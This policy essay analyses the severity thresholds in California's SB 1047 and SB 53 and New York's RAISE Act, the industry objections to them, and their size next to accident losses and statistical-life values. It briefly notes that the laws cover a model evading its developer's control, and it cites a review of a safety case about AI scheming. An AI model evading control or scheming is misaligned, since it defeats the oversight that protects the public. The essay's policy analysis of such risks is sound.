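# The industry objection that AI catastrophe thresholds capture ordinary accident-scale harms

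## The laws and the figures in dispute

Since 2024 the legislatures of California and New York have passed three bills aimed at disasters that the most advanced artificial intelligence systems might cause or help cause. The bills distinguish disasters from lesser harms by the number of people killed or hurt or by the dollar value of the damage. The California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 set the damage threshold at $500 million. The laws that California and New York have adopted since then set the threshold at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

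Trade groups, venture investors and some AI developers have objected to such thresholds. They argue that accidents can cause losses of that size, and that a law treating those losses as catastrophes makes the builder of a general-purpose tool (one with many uses, most of them chosen by people other than its maker) answer for harms that the makers of other tools do not answer for. Judging this objection requires knowing what the figures apply to, which public summaries of the bills often get slightly wrong.

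The bills are California's SB 1047 (the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act) and SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. SB 1047 never became law. The law firm Goodwin describes it as a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the two share much of their structure.

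### Three kinds of threshold

A severity threshold is the number of casualties or dollars of damage at which a law treats a harm as catastrophic. Usually, no such event has happened yet. SB 53 uses the threshold mainly to define which risks a developer's safety planning must cover. The company has to assess and manage the risk of losses on that scale, and publish how it does so. The threshold does not affect which companies have to plan.

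Coverage depends on two other numbers, a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds of training. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

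A company that trains a model past the compute line and earns $400 million a year must publish a fairly basic transparency report on the model. If its revenue grows to $600 million, then from the following year it must also write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. A company whose models all sit below the compute line has neither duty, however much damage one of its products might do, though the general law of negligence and crime still applies to it. The California legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, conceding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

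The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning was itself large enough and cost more than $10 million. Unlike SB 53, it had no test based on the developer's revenue.

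"The $500 million threshold" is ambiguous because the figure appears in both California texts. In SB 1047 it is an amount of damage, while in SB 53 it is an amount of revenue and the damage figure is $1 billion.

The thresholds also differ in how easily they can change. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend updates to the legislature, but that list does not include the severity threshold. SB 53 also does not index its $1 billion figure to inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its damage figure annually from 2026. New York's statute requires the responsible office, in the Department of Financial Services, to publish a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended updates to the act, which could include changes to the severity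 threshold.

### What the definitions cover

SB 1047's term for a harm above the threshold was "critical harm". The enrolled bill, the final text that went to the governor, listed four categories:

- Mass casualties that follow when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for it.
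- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the conduct results in death, great bodily injury or property loss and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it.
- Other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the harms in the other categories.

The bill's definitions give no number for "mass casualties." The weapons category has no dollar threshold as an alternative, so dollar thresholds apply only to cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Unlike the others, the last category names no particular kind of conduct, and its severity is defined by reference to the rest of the list.

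SB 53 replaced critical harm with "catastrophic risk", and the change of noun matters: the older term refers to a harm, the newer one to the chance of a harm. A catastrophic risk has to be both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to a loss of a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The loss must arise from a single incident, and in that incident a frontier model must do at least one of these things:

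- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These are the harm pathways, the kinds of conduct a harm must arise from to count. SB 53 has no catch-all like SB 1047's closing category, so even a $5 billion loss would fall outside the definition if it came about in some other way.

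The wording also counts serious injuries alongside deaths, which summaries tend to omit. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would reach the figure. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis for a hearing that September, refers to risks that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", although the document gives the full wording a page later. SB 53's definitions do not specify how severe an injury must be to count as serious.

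SB 53 counts damage to intangible property but not a fall in the value of equity, so a drop of billions in a company's market value after an AI incident would not count toward the law's billion-dollar damage threshold. The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model), risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

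SB 53's causal test is a material contribution to the harm through the developer's model, but the law does not define material contribution. SB 1047 required that the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

New York's legislature first passed its bill in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* (2025), kept the term critical harm and defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Harm inflicted by another person would count against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the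 person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

That version, like SB 1047, based coverage on spending. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. The bill could also cover smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, if the computing power cost the developer more than $5 million.

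The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), repealed the June text and replaced it with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, nearly word for word, and its compute and revenue thresholds. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, policy analyst Justine Gluck finds the two definitions identical. She notes that the passage on third parties is gone, and that New York's act exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

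| | SB 1047 (enrolled) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
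| Harm pathways | Weapons; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable harms | Weapons; autonomous cyberattack or listed crime; evading control | Weapons; autonomous crime | Same as SB 53 |
| Money test for coverage | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
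| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Replaced, March 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |

The laws also differ in whether they cover only general-purpose models, which bears on the complaint about general-purpose tools. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a frontier model must be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A specialised system of the same size would therefore not be covered. SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act had no such requirement.

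### How the bills fared, and who took sides

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 and carried it through the Senate in the spring of 2024. The Assembly approved it on August 28, by 41 votes to 9 according to Fortune (2024), and the Senate passed the final text the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside organisations that back it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors. The main opponents it lists are trade associations: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

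After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some of these groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments, which had narrowed the bill in about a dozen ways to address opponents' concerns.

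In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Encode, by then renamed Encode AI, backed it. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, opposed it, and IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, quotes the alliance's letter to legislative leaders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Caitlin Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment passed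 its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27. As of October 2026, developers are subject to California's definition, and New York's nearly identical one takes effect in January 2027.

Congress could override both states' figures, though an executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed soon after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. Pozza, Scott and White, writing on the amended act, describe the administration's efforts to promote a comprehensive federal statute in place of a patchwork of state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. Both states also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal scheme for reporting safety incidents, should one exist.

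## What opponents of the bills argued

Opponents of the three bills wrote very little about severity thresholds. Their letters to legislators and governors mostly complained that the bills covered too many models, too many kinds of misuse, or too much of what other people might do with a developer's product. Two groups quoted the casualty and dollar figures when criticising the definition in letters against SB 53, but neither asked the legislature to raise the figures.

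### Letters against SB 1047

Opponents made their most sweeping claim about harm in May 2024, when ten organisations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to a California Senate committee against an early version of SB 1047. In their letter, SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), they argued that the bill aimed to stop developers from building models that would result in "any kind of foreseeable harm", even harm that did not come from the model itself.

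A few paragraphs later the same organisations described something much narrower than any kind of foreseeable harm. They said the bill's central term at that stage, "hazardous capability", meant the ability to help cause certain grave harms, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or something equally serious, that would be much harder to cause without the model. They found the bill's treatment of other people's changes to a model too broad, because a model counted as hazardous even if the dangerous ability emerged only after outside experts had modified it to demonstrate the danger. This complaint was about whose conduct counts against a developer, and it gives little support to the idea that the bill covered small harms.

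The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) repeated the May letter's sentence almost word for word that August. NVCA (2024) also objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. That wording seems to come from a superseded draft, because four days earlier another opponent had quoted the bill as requiring "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The association appears to have borrowed both the sentence and the outdated wording, so its agreement with the letter adds little independent evidence.

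The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a more specific complaint just before the Assembly vote, by which time the bill used the term "critical harm". In the chamber's *Floor Alert*, a one-sided briefing of the kind lobbyists give legislators before a vote, they objected that the definition was so broad that it included "automated phishing campaigns" as well as weapons of mass destruction. Phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is among the most common computer crimes, so it is a good example for anyone arguing that a catastrophe law covers everyday crime. The chamber did not identify the clause it meant, presumably the one on autonomous crime, or mention that the damage would have to reach $500 million.

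The other opponent to have quoted the bill's newer wording was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Its *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) replies to Senator Wiener, who had accused the firm of fearmongering. The firm argued that a bill aimed at AI would add little because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. This redundancy argument fits awkwardly with the complaint that the bill's harms are ordinary, since Congress made these acts serious crimes because they are grave. The federal statutes the firm cited also punish people who build weapons or attack computers, whereas SB 1047 would have placed requirements on AI developers beforehand.

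The firm warned that the bill might sweep in "a wide array of ordinary tools". It was criticising the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments", rather than objecting that the bill covered accident-scale harms. Even if a tool met this definition, no duty would have applied unless it was a covered model or derived from one, which excludes spreadsheets and thermostats. A small company's product built on a modified copy of a covered model could still have been covered because, as the firm noted, the bill set no separate cost or compute threshold for such copies.

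Andreessen Horowitz also made a better argument about breadth, based on incentives. The bill then required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, the nature and magnitude of the critical harms their model might cause. The firm predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every dire possibility, however unlikely, and that regulators would learn little from the resulting documents. If so, even a narrow legal definition could produce broad and useless paperwork. The chamber acknowledged that later amendments had addressed the perjury penalty, but any law that requires companies to disclose risks and punishes omissions gives them some reason to list too many.

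Startups made their case through Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage companies, whose letter more than 140 technology companies signed. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, they had four concerns:

- Developers would be liable for other people's misuse.
- The technical thresholds for coverage would soon become arbitrary.
- The shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development.
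- The terms were so vague that judges could interpret them as they liked.

ITPro's account includes no complaint about the size of the harms covered.

At the end of August, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) urged Newsom to veto the bill. In CTA's *SB 1047, Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), they argued that it would make developers anticipate and mitigate every way that anyone could misuse their models. This description omits the severity threshold, which limited the duty to misuse that could lead to critical harm. Foreseeing all such misuse would still be hard, but the duty was narrower than the associations described.

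Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he considered it too broad. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in a July 2025 analysis of SB 53, he objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, whether or not the setting was risky. Raising the damage threshold from $500 million to $5 billion would not have answered this objection, because it was about the bill covering low-risk uses of large models.

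### Letters against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

These groups came closest to objecting to the figures in the summer of 2025, when the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations asked for changes to SB 53. The bill then set its casualty figure at more than 100 people and counted losses from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. The coalition argued that the definition covered risks that already exist. It wrote that people could misuse AI models of any size to cause "multiple deaths and high property damage", much as criminals already use computers and the internet to disrupt infrastructure with ransomware.

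The coalition claimed that losses of this size are nothing new, but it compared AI with other technology that people misuse on purpose. It did not mention accidents or propose a higher figure. It wanted the law to focus on marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds to what people could already do with earlier technology. It also wanted the definition to exclude such things as blackmail, theft by deception, publicly available data and cyber threats.

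Both sides quoted the same sentence from Newsom's working group, which recommended that policymakers ask whether AI models present risks beyond those society is accustomed to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The coalition quoted it to argue that the bill fell short. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it to introduce the bill's definition, and argued that each of the listed capabilities would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. The committee said that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

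The committee's reply is strong for weapons and fairly strong for sophisticated cyberattacks, but weak for theft and extortion, which people with no expertise commit every day. The committee also argued that a model might make it possible to commit those crimes at scale with little human involvement, but that is a claim about automation and needs its own evidence. The final text of SB 53 partly addressed the coalition's objection with its single-incident rule, its exclusion for publicly accessible information and its human-oversight condition for cyberattacks and crimes, but it still lists theft and extortion.

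The committee also defended the severity threshold, writing that it was high enough to capture "only the most dire situations". In the same document, it set out amendments that cut the casualty figure from 100 people to 50 without giving a reason, which left it open to criticism from anyone who thought the figures too low.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, wrote to the legislature about five weeks later. In its letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Alliance quoted the revised definition in full, including the new figure of 50, and called the definition unworkable. It objected to the wording around the figures. It considered "materially contribute" overly broad and perhaps impossible to determine, and it thought the list of capabilities was too broad because it covered a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack or "evade" control. The Alliance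 did not comment on the halving of the figure, which is weak evidence that its size was not what worried the software industry.

The alliance did raise one narrow drafting question that concerns small harms more directly than anything else in the industry's letters. Developers would have to report any harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the alliance found it unclear whether this meant only harm above the threshold or some other, undefined harm. Suppose a model helps someone attempt a mass poisoning that injures six people. On one reading, the developer would have nothing to report under that heading because the harm fell below the threshold. On the other, the developer would have to report it because the risk was catastrophic and part of it materialized.

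Opponents of New York's RAISE Act came closer to the language of accidents. In May 2025 eight organisations and one individual signed *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a letter from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They compared the developer's position to that of a car manufacturer responsible for "every accident on the road". The comparison is about who should answer for a harm, and they did not claim that a road accident could reach the bill's thresholds.

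A month later the trade association NetChoice asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, drew analogies to a speeding driver and a criminal who writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor. He also called the bill's standards "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with almost unlimited uses, citing phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable" and "unreasonable risk".

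Opponents in New York often called the bills vague. The American Innovators Network's *Stop the RAISE Act*, a campaign page aimed at lawmakers, objects that the state's AI bills define "critical harm" in vague terms. The AI Alliance called the RAISE Act's risk and transparency requirements vague and overly broad, and criticised it for placing liability on developers for downstream uses they cannot control. The vagueness objection is fair for words like "reasonable", which give a company little guidance until a court has interpreted them. The threshold in the June text, 100 casualties or $1 billion, is the least vague part of the definition, though the figures may be badly chosen.

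Others focused on cost. In a letter published in Empire Report as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, investors said they feared that safety protocols and annual audits would make it harder for the state to attract AI companies. The National Law Review reports a claim by Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, that Andreessen Horowitz had been calling legislators to rally opposition. There is no written record of what its staff argued on those calls.

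### The argument in premises

None of these opponents, in the letters described here, compared the figures with a bus crash, a plant fire or any similar accident. Someone may have done so at a hearing or in private. But the argument that the thresholds capture accident-scale losses is a reconstruction, and it should not be attributed to any of the groups named so far. It combines things they did argue with a premise about size that they left out:

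1. A loss of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or of $500 million or $1 billion, is the kind of loss that an accident can cause.
2. The legal definitions reach ordinary accidents and crimes in which an AI model plays some part.
3. The makers of other general-purpose tools bear no comparable duty.
4. The duty imposes a heavy burden.

Therefore the laws miss their stated purpose, which is to prevent catastrophes.

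Opponents made many arguments for the later premises. The chamber's phishing example supports premise 2, as does its coalition's argument about ransomware. The analogies with engines, cars and word processors were meant to support premise 3, and Andreessen Horowitz added that regulation of technology companies normally begins when a product reaches consumers. Nearly all opponents asserted premise 4. Venture investors stressed that startups have small teams and little money for lawyers, and several groups singled out the penalties in SB 1047, which were up to 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

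Premise 1 matters less to the argument than its position suggests. If it is wrong to hold a toolmaker responsible for a stranger's crime, it is wrong whether the crime does a million dollars of damage or a hundred billion, so Hedger's objection would apply however high the threshold was raised. Opponents probably spent so little effort on the figures because their main complaint was about responsibility, and a higher threshold would still have left the developer responsible.

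Premise 2 also does not follow from premise 1. Under each of these laws, a harm counts only if it is large enough and arises through one of the harm pathways. A factory fire could cost $2 billion and meet the first condition without meeting the second. To show that the laws cover ordinary accidents, someone would have to find an accident that meets both conditions, which cannot be established from the accident figures alone.

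Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. The premises describe over-inclusion, which means that a rule covers cases outside its purpose. Most rules do this to some extent. A speed limit can prevent crashes even though it also applies to careful drivers on empty roads. To show that an AI law misses its purpose, opponents would have to show that the unwanted cases are so numerous or expensive that they crowd out the cases the legislature cared about. A more defensible conclusion is that the laws cost more than their purpose requires. Premise 4 then matters most, because covering a few extra cases is a minor fault if complying is cheap.

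### Were the harms theoretical or ordinary?

Some opponents complained that the bills covered everyday crime, and others that they covered things that had never happened. In August 2024 the Chamber of Progress and seven other organisations wrote to Newsom that the harms SB 1047 addressed were "entirely theoretical" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). Todd O'Boyle, a policy director at the Chamber of Progress, complained of laws based on "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*).

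The coalition pointed out that there were no real-world examples of people misusing foundation models to cause mass casualties. This was a reasonable point in August 2024, but a limited argument against a law meant to prevent a first example. Newsom, who vetoed the bill as the opponents wanted, wrote in his veto message that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The coalition also cited research concluding that large language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That research concerns whether a model might become dangerous by itself, not whether it could help a person make a weapon, which was the harm the coalition had just quoted from the bill.

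The complaints that the harms were theoretical and that they were ordinary are compatible if they refer to different parts of the definition. The coalition quoted only SB 1047's weapons category, which required mass casualties and had no dollar figure. The chamber's phishing example falls under the autonomous crime category, where $500 million of damage was enough. A critic could consistently hold that AI-assisted weapons attacks were speculative and that the dollar threshold covered familiar kinds of crime.

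The chamber came close to making this distinction. In a single bullet point of its *Floor Alert*, it called weapons risks "speculative" and complained about phishing, applying each complaint to a different harm, but it never connected phishing to the dollar figure. The Chamber of Progress coalition did not make the distinction at all. It quoted the weapons category as one thing that critical harm "includes", then declared the bill's harms theoretical without discussing the rest.

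Several organisations complained both that the bills covered harms that were too common and that they covered harms that were too remote. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group signed the May 2024 letter about "any kind of foreseeable harm", which also referred to "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". That August it signed the letter calling the harms theoretical. SIIA also signed the May letter and, a year later, the New York letter, which compared liability for "unpredictable or theoretical harms" to holding car manufacturers liable for every road accident. Road accidents, however, are real and, in the aggregate, predictable. Some inconsistency is likely in coalition letters because they are compromises between groups with different priorities, but these letters don't make clear which harms the signatories considered too remote and which too common.

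In 2025 the Chamber of Progress called SB 53's definition "vague and overreaching" and also complained of hypothetical scenarios. The two complaints are consistent, because the group meant that the definition covered too many imaginary events. That is an objection to the definition's breadth, and it doesn't address ordinary harms. The group also attributed the phrase "materially likely" to the definition, but the phrase does not appear in the text that the committee printed.

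The two complaints can also be reconciled in a way that is less helpful to the opponents. Phishing is ordinary, but a phishing campaign that an AI model runs with little human oversight and that does $500 million of damage is not. The example may therefore describe a familiar kind of conduct at a scale that is still theoretical. If so, the severity threshold worked as intended, because it excluded everyday phishing and covered only a version that most people would consider a disaster.

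The two complaints also call for different responses. Legislators who thought the bill covered ordinary crime could have raised the dollar figure or removed theft and fraud from the definition, while those who thought the harms were theoretical would have waited for more evidence before passing anything. Limiting SB 1047 to its weapons category would have fully addressed the phishing example, but the bill would then have covered only harms that the Chamber of Progress had called theoretical.

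## How large a loss of fifty lives or a billion dollars is

Accidents can cause losses above the thresholds in these laws, so the objection's first premise is true. How much this supports the objection depends on how often such accidents happen. It would be odd to call a loss a catastrophe if one that large happened somewhere in the country every week, but much less odd if it happened once in twenty years. The frequency differs a good deal between deaths, serious injuries and property damage.

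### Deaths and injuries

Road crashes in the United States almost never kill more than fifty people. In one of the worst, near Carrollton, Kentucky, in May 1988, a drunk driver's pickup truck hit a church group's bus, which caught fire. Of the 67 people aboard, 27 died and 34 were injured. The deaths alone are just over half of the 51 casualties that SB 53 requires.

A single airliner crash can kill more than fifty people, but this seldom happens. No accident involving a US passenger airline killed more than fifty between November 2001 and January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, killing 67. A 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, killed exactly fifty. Airliner crashes that kill more than fifty are more frequent worldwide, with one or two in each year from 2021 through 2024.

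If the laws counted only deaths, nearly every transport accident in any one country would fall below the casualty threshold. But SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count a serious injury the same as a death, which makes the threshold much easier to reach. The Carrollton crash would reach 51 if 24 of the 34 injuries were serious. So would a crash that most newspapers would report as killing three people, if it also seriously injured 48.

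How much counting serious injuries lowers the threshold depends on what "serious" means, which SB 53 doesn't define. If a broken wrist is serious, an overturned coach or a gas leak at a factory could produce 51 casualties without killing anyone, but very few accidents would qualify if only life-threatening injuries count. The premise that the thresholds are accident-sized is strongest here, so it's a little surprising that the trade associations didn't criticise this word when their letters criticised so many others in the definition.

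### Property losses

Large industrial losses are easier to count than casualties because insurers and brokers keep lists of them. Marsh, an insurance broker, ranks the hundred most expensive accidents in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries. The latest edition, *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*, covers property damage, debris removal and clean-up but excludes lost business, injuries and legal claims, so it fairly closely matches the property damage that counts under SB 53.

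An earlier edition, Marsh's *100 Largest Losses in the Hydrocarbon Industry 1974-2019* (2020), put the total for all hundred losses at $43.2 billion, an average of $432 million. Even the worst accidents of a dangerous industry over 46 years therefore averaged less than SB 1047's $500 million threshold and less than half of SB 53's $1 billion. Given that total, at most 43 of the accidents could have cost more than $1 billion, which is fewer than one a year worldwide, and the true number must be much lower because the other accidents were expensive too.

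Losses above $500 million are more common, but they occur unevenly. Eight of the hundred happened in 2018 and 2019 and cost a total of $4.5 billion, an average of about $560 million, so at least one must have exceeded $500 million. ProgramBusiness, an insurance news site, reported two new entries for 2020 and 2021, a refinery fire in South Africa and a gas plant fire in Norway. Together they cost $500 million, so neither can have reached that figure alone. For 2022 and 2023, Marsh again found only two accidents above $240 million, the minimum loss for the list.

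The latest edition adds one accident, a fire at a California refinery in February 2025. Hydrocarbons escaped while workers were preparing for maintenance, and Marsh cites poor control of the work as a contributing factor. This was an ordinary industrial accident, but Marsh ranks it tenth of the hundred, which suggests that the damage was well above $500 million.

Insurance Journal (2010) reported Marsh's estimate that a 1989 plant explosion in Texas caused a loss of $1.3 billion, second only to the $1.6 billion loss of a North Sea platform the year before. The estimate is probably in later prices, since Marsh adjusts old losses for inflation to compare them, so the damage in 1989 dollars may have been less than $1 billion. The explosion killed 23 workers and injured well over a hundred other people. The deaths alone were less than half of SB 53's casualty figure, but 28 serious injuries in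 addition to the deaths would have been enough to pass it.

These lists cover one group of industries, so they understate how often accidents of all kinds cause such losses. They omit software failures, for example. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's and SaferAI, cites two. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

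The premise is therefore more accurate for some thresholds than for others. Heavy industry probably has an accident that causes $500 million in losses every few years, so opponents of SB 1047 could fairly have called its threshold accident-sized. Accidents that cause $1 billion in property losses are much rarer. An accident of either size would also have to meet the rest of a law's definition, including its harm pathways, to be covered.

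### Comparing lives with dollars

SB 53 treats the casualty figure and the damage figure as alternatives, which implies that the two losses are about equally serious. One way to check is with the value of a statistical life, which government analysts use to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of a person. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

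The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024. At the current value:

- Fifty deaths are equivalent to $710 million.
- SB 53's $1 billion is equivalent to about 70 deaths.
- SB 1047's $500 million was equivalent to about 35 deaths.
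- The 100 casualties in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, if all of them were deaths, are equivalent to $1.42 billion.

SB 53's two thresholds are therefore fairly close when every casualty is a death. The $1 billion damage threshold is about 1.4 times the value of fifty deaths. At the earlier threshold of 100 people, the deaths were instead worth about 1.4 times $1 billion. Halving the number made the casualty threshold the easier one to reach. This comparison doesn't explain the cut, since neither 50 nor 100 deaths comes closer than the other to matching $1 billion.

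The two figures no longer match once injuries are counted. Government analysts value an injury less than a death, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets out separate values for preventing injuries. If, for illustration, a serious injury is worth a tenth of a death, the crash with 3 dead and 48 badly hurt would be equivalent to 7.8 deaths, or about $111 million. An accident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would come to about $72 million. Both would exceed SB 53's casualty figure, yet a fire that did $900 million of damage would exceed neither figure.

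The legislature may have chosen this because property owners can insure and replace buildings, while fifty badly hurt people can't be made whole in the same way. It might also have preferred a simple count to a formula with fractions. Still, the injury clause is stronger evidence than the billion-dollar threshold that the law covers accident-sized losses.

SB 53 doesn't index its damage figure, so inflation will slowly reduce the number of deaths that $1 billion represents. The department valued a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012, which made $1 billion equivalent to about 110 deaths, against 70 now. If that value keeps growing at the rate of the past 13 years, about 3.5 percent a year, $1 billion will be equivalent to fewer than 51 deaths by about 2035. That would strengthen the objection that the dollar figure is too low.

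### Other scales of severity

Safety authorities, disaster researchers and AI developers set very different thresholds for what counts as a large harm. Bodies that respond to accidents set the lowest. In its *Investigation* guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the term "major incident" for an event that calls for more than a routine response and causes, or could cause, multiple serious injuries or loss of life. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, lists an event if it kills ten people or affects a hundred.

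The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises on protecting important sites from attack, sets its "severe" level higher. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the level begins at 101 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of damage from a single incident. The review's team adopted a similar definition of severe harm after looking at this scale and the RAISE Act.

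OpenAI's threshold is far higher still. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Scale | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, "major incident" | Multiple serious injuries, or loss of life | Extensive property damage |
| EM-DAT, entry in the database | 10 killed or 100 affected | No figure |
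| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Protective Security Authority, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

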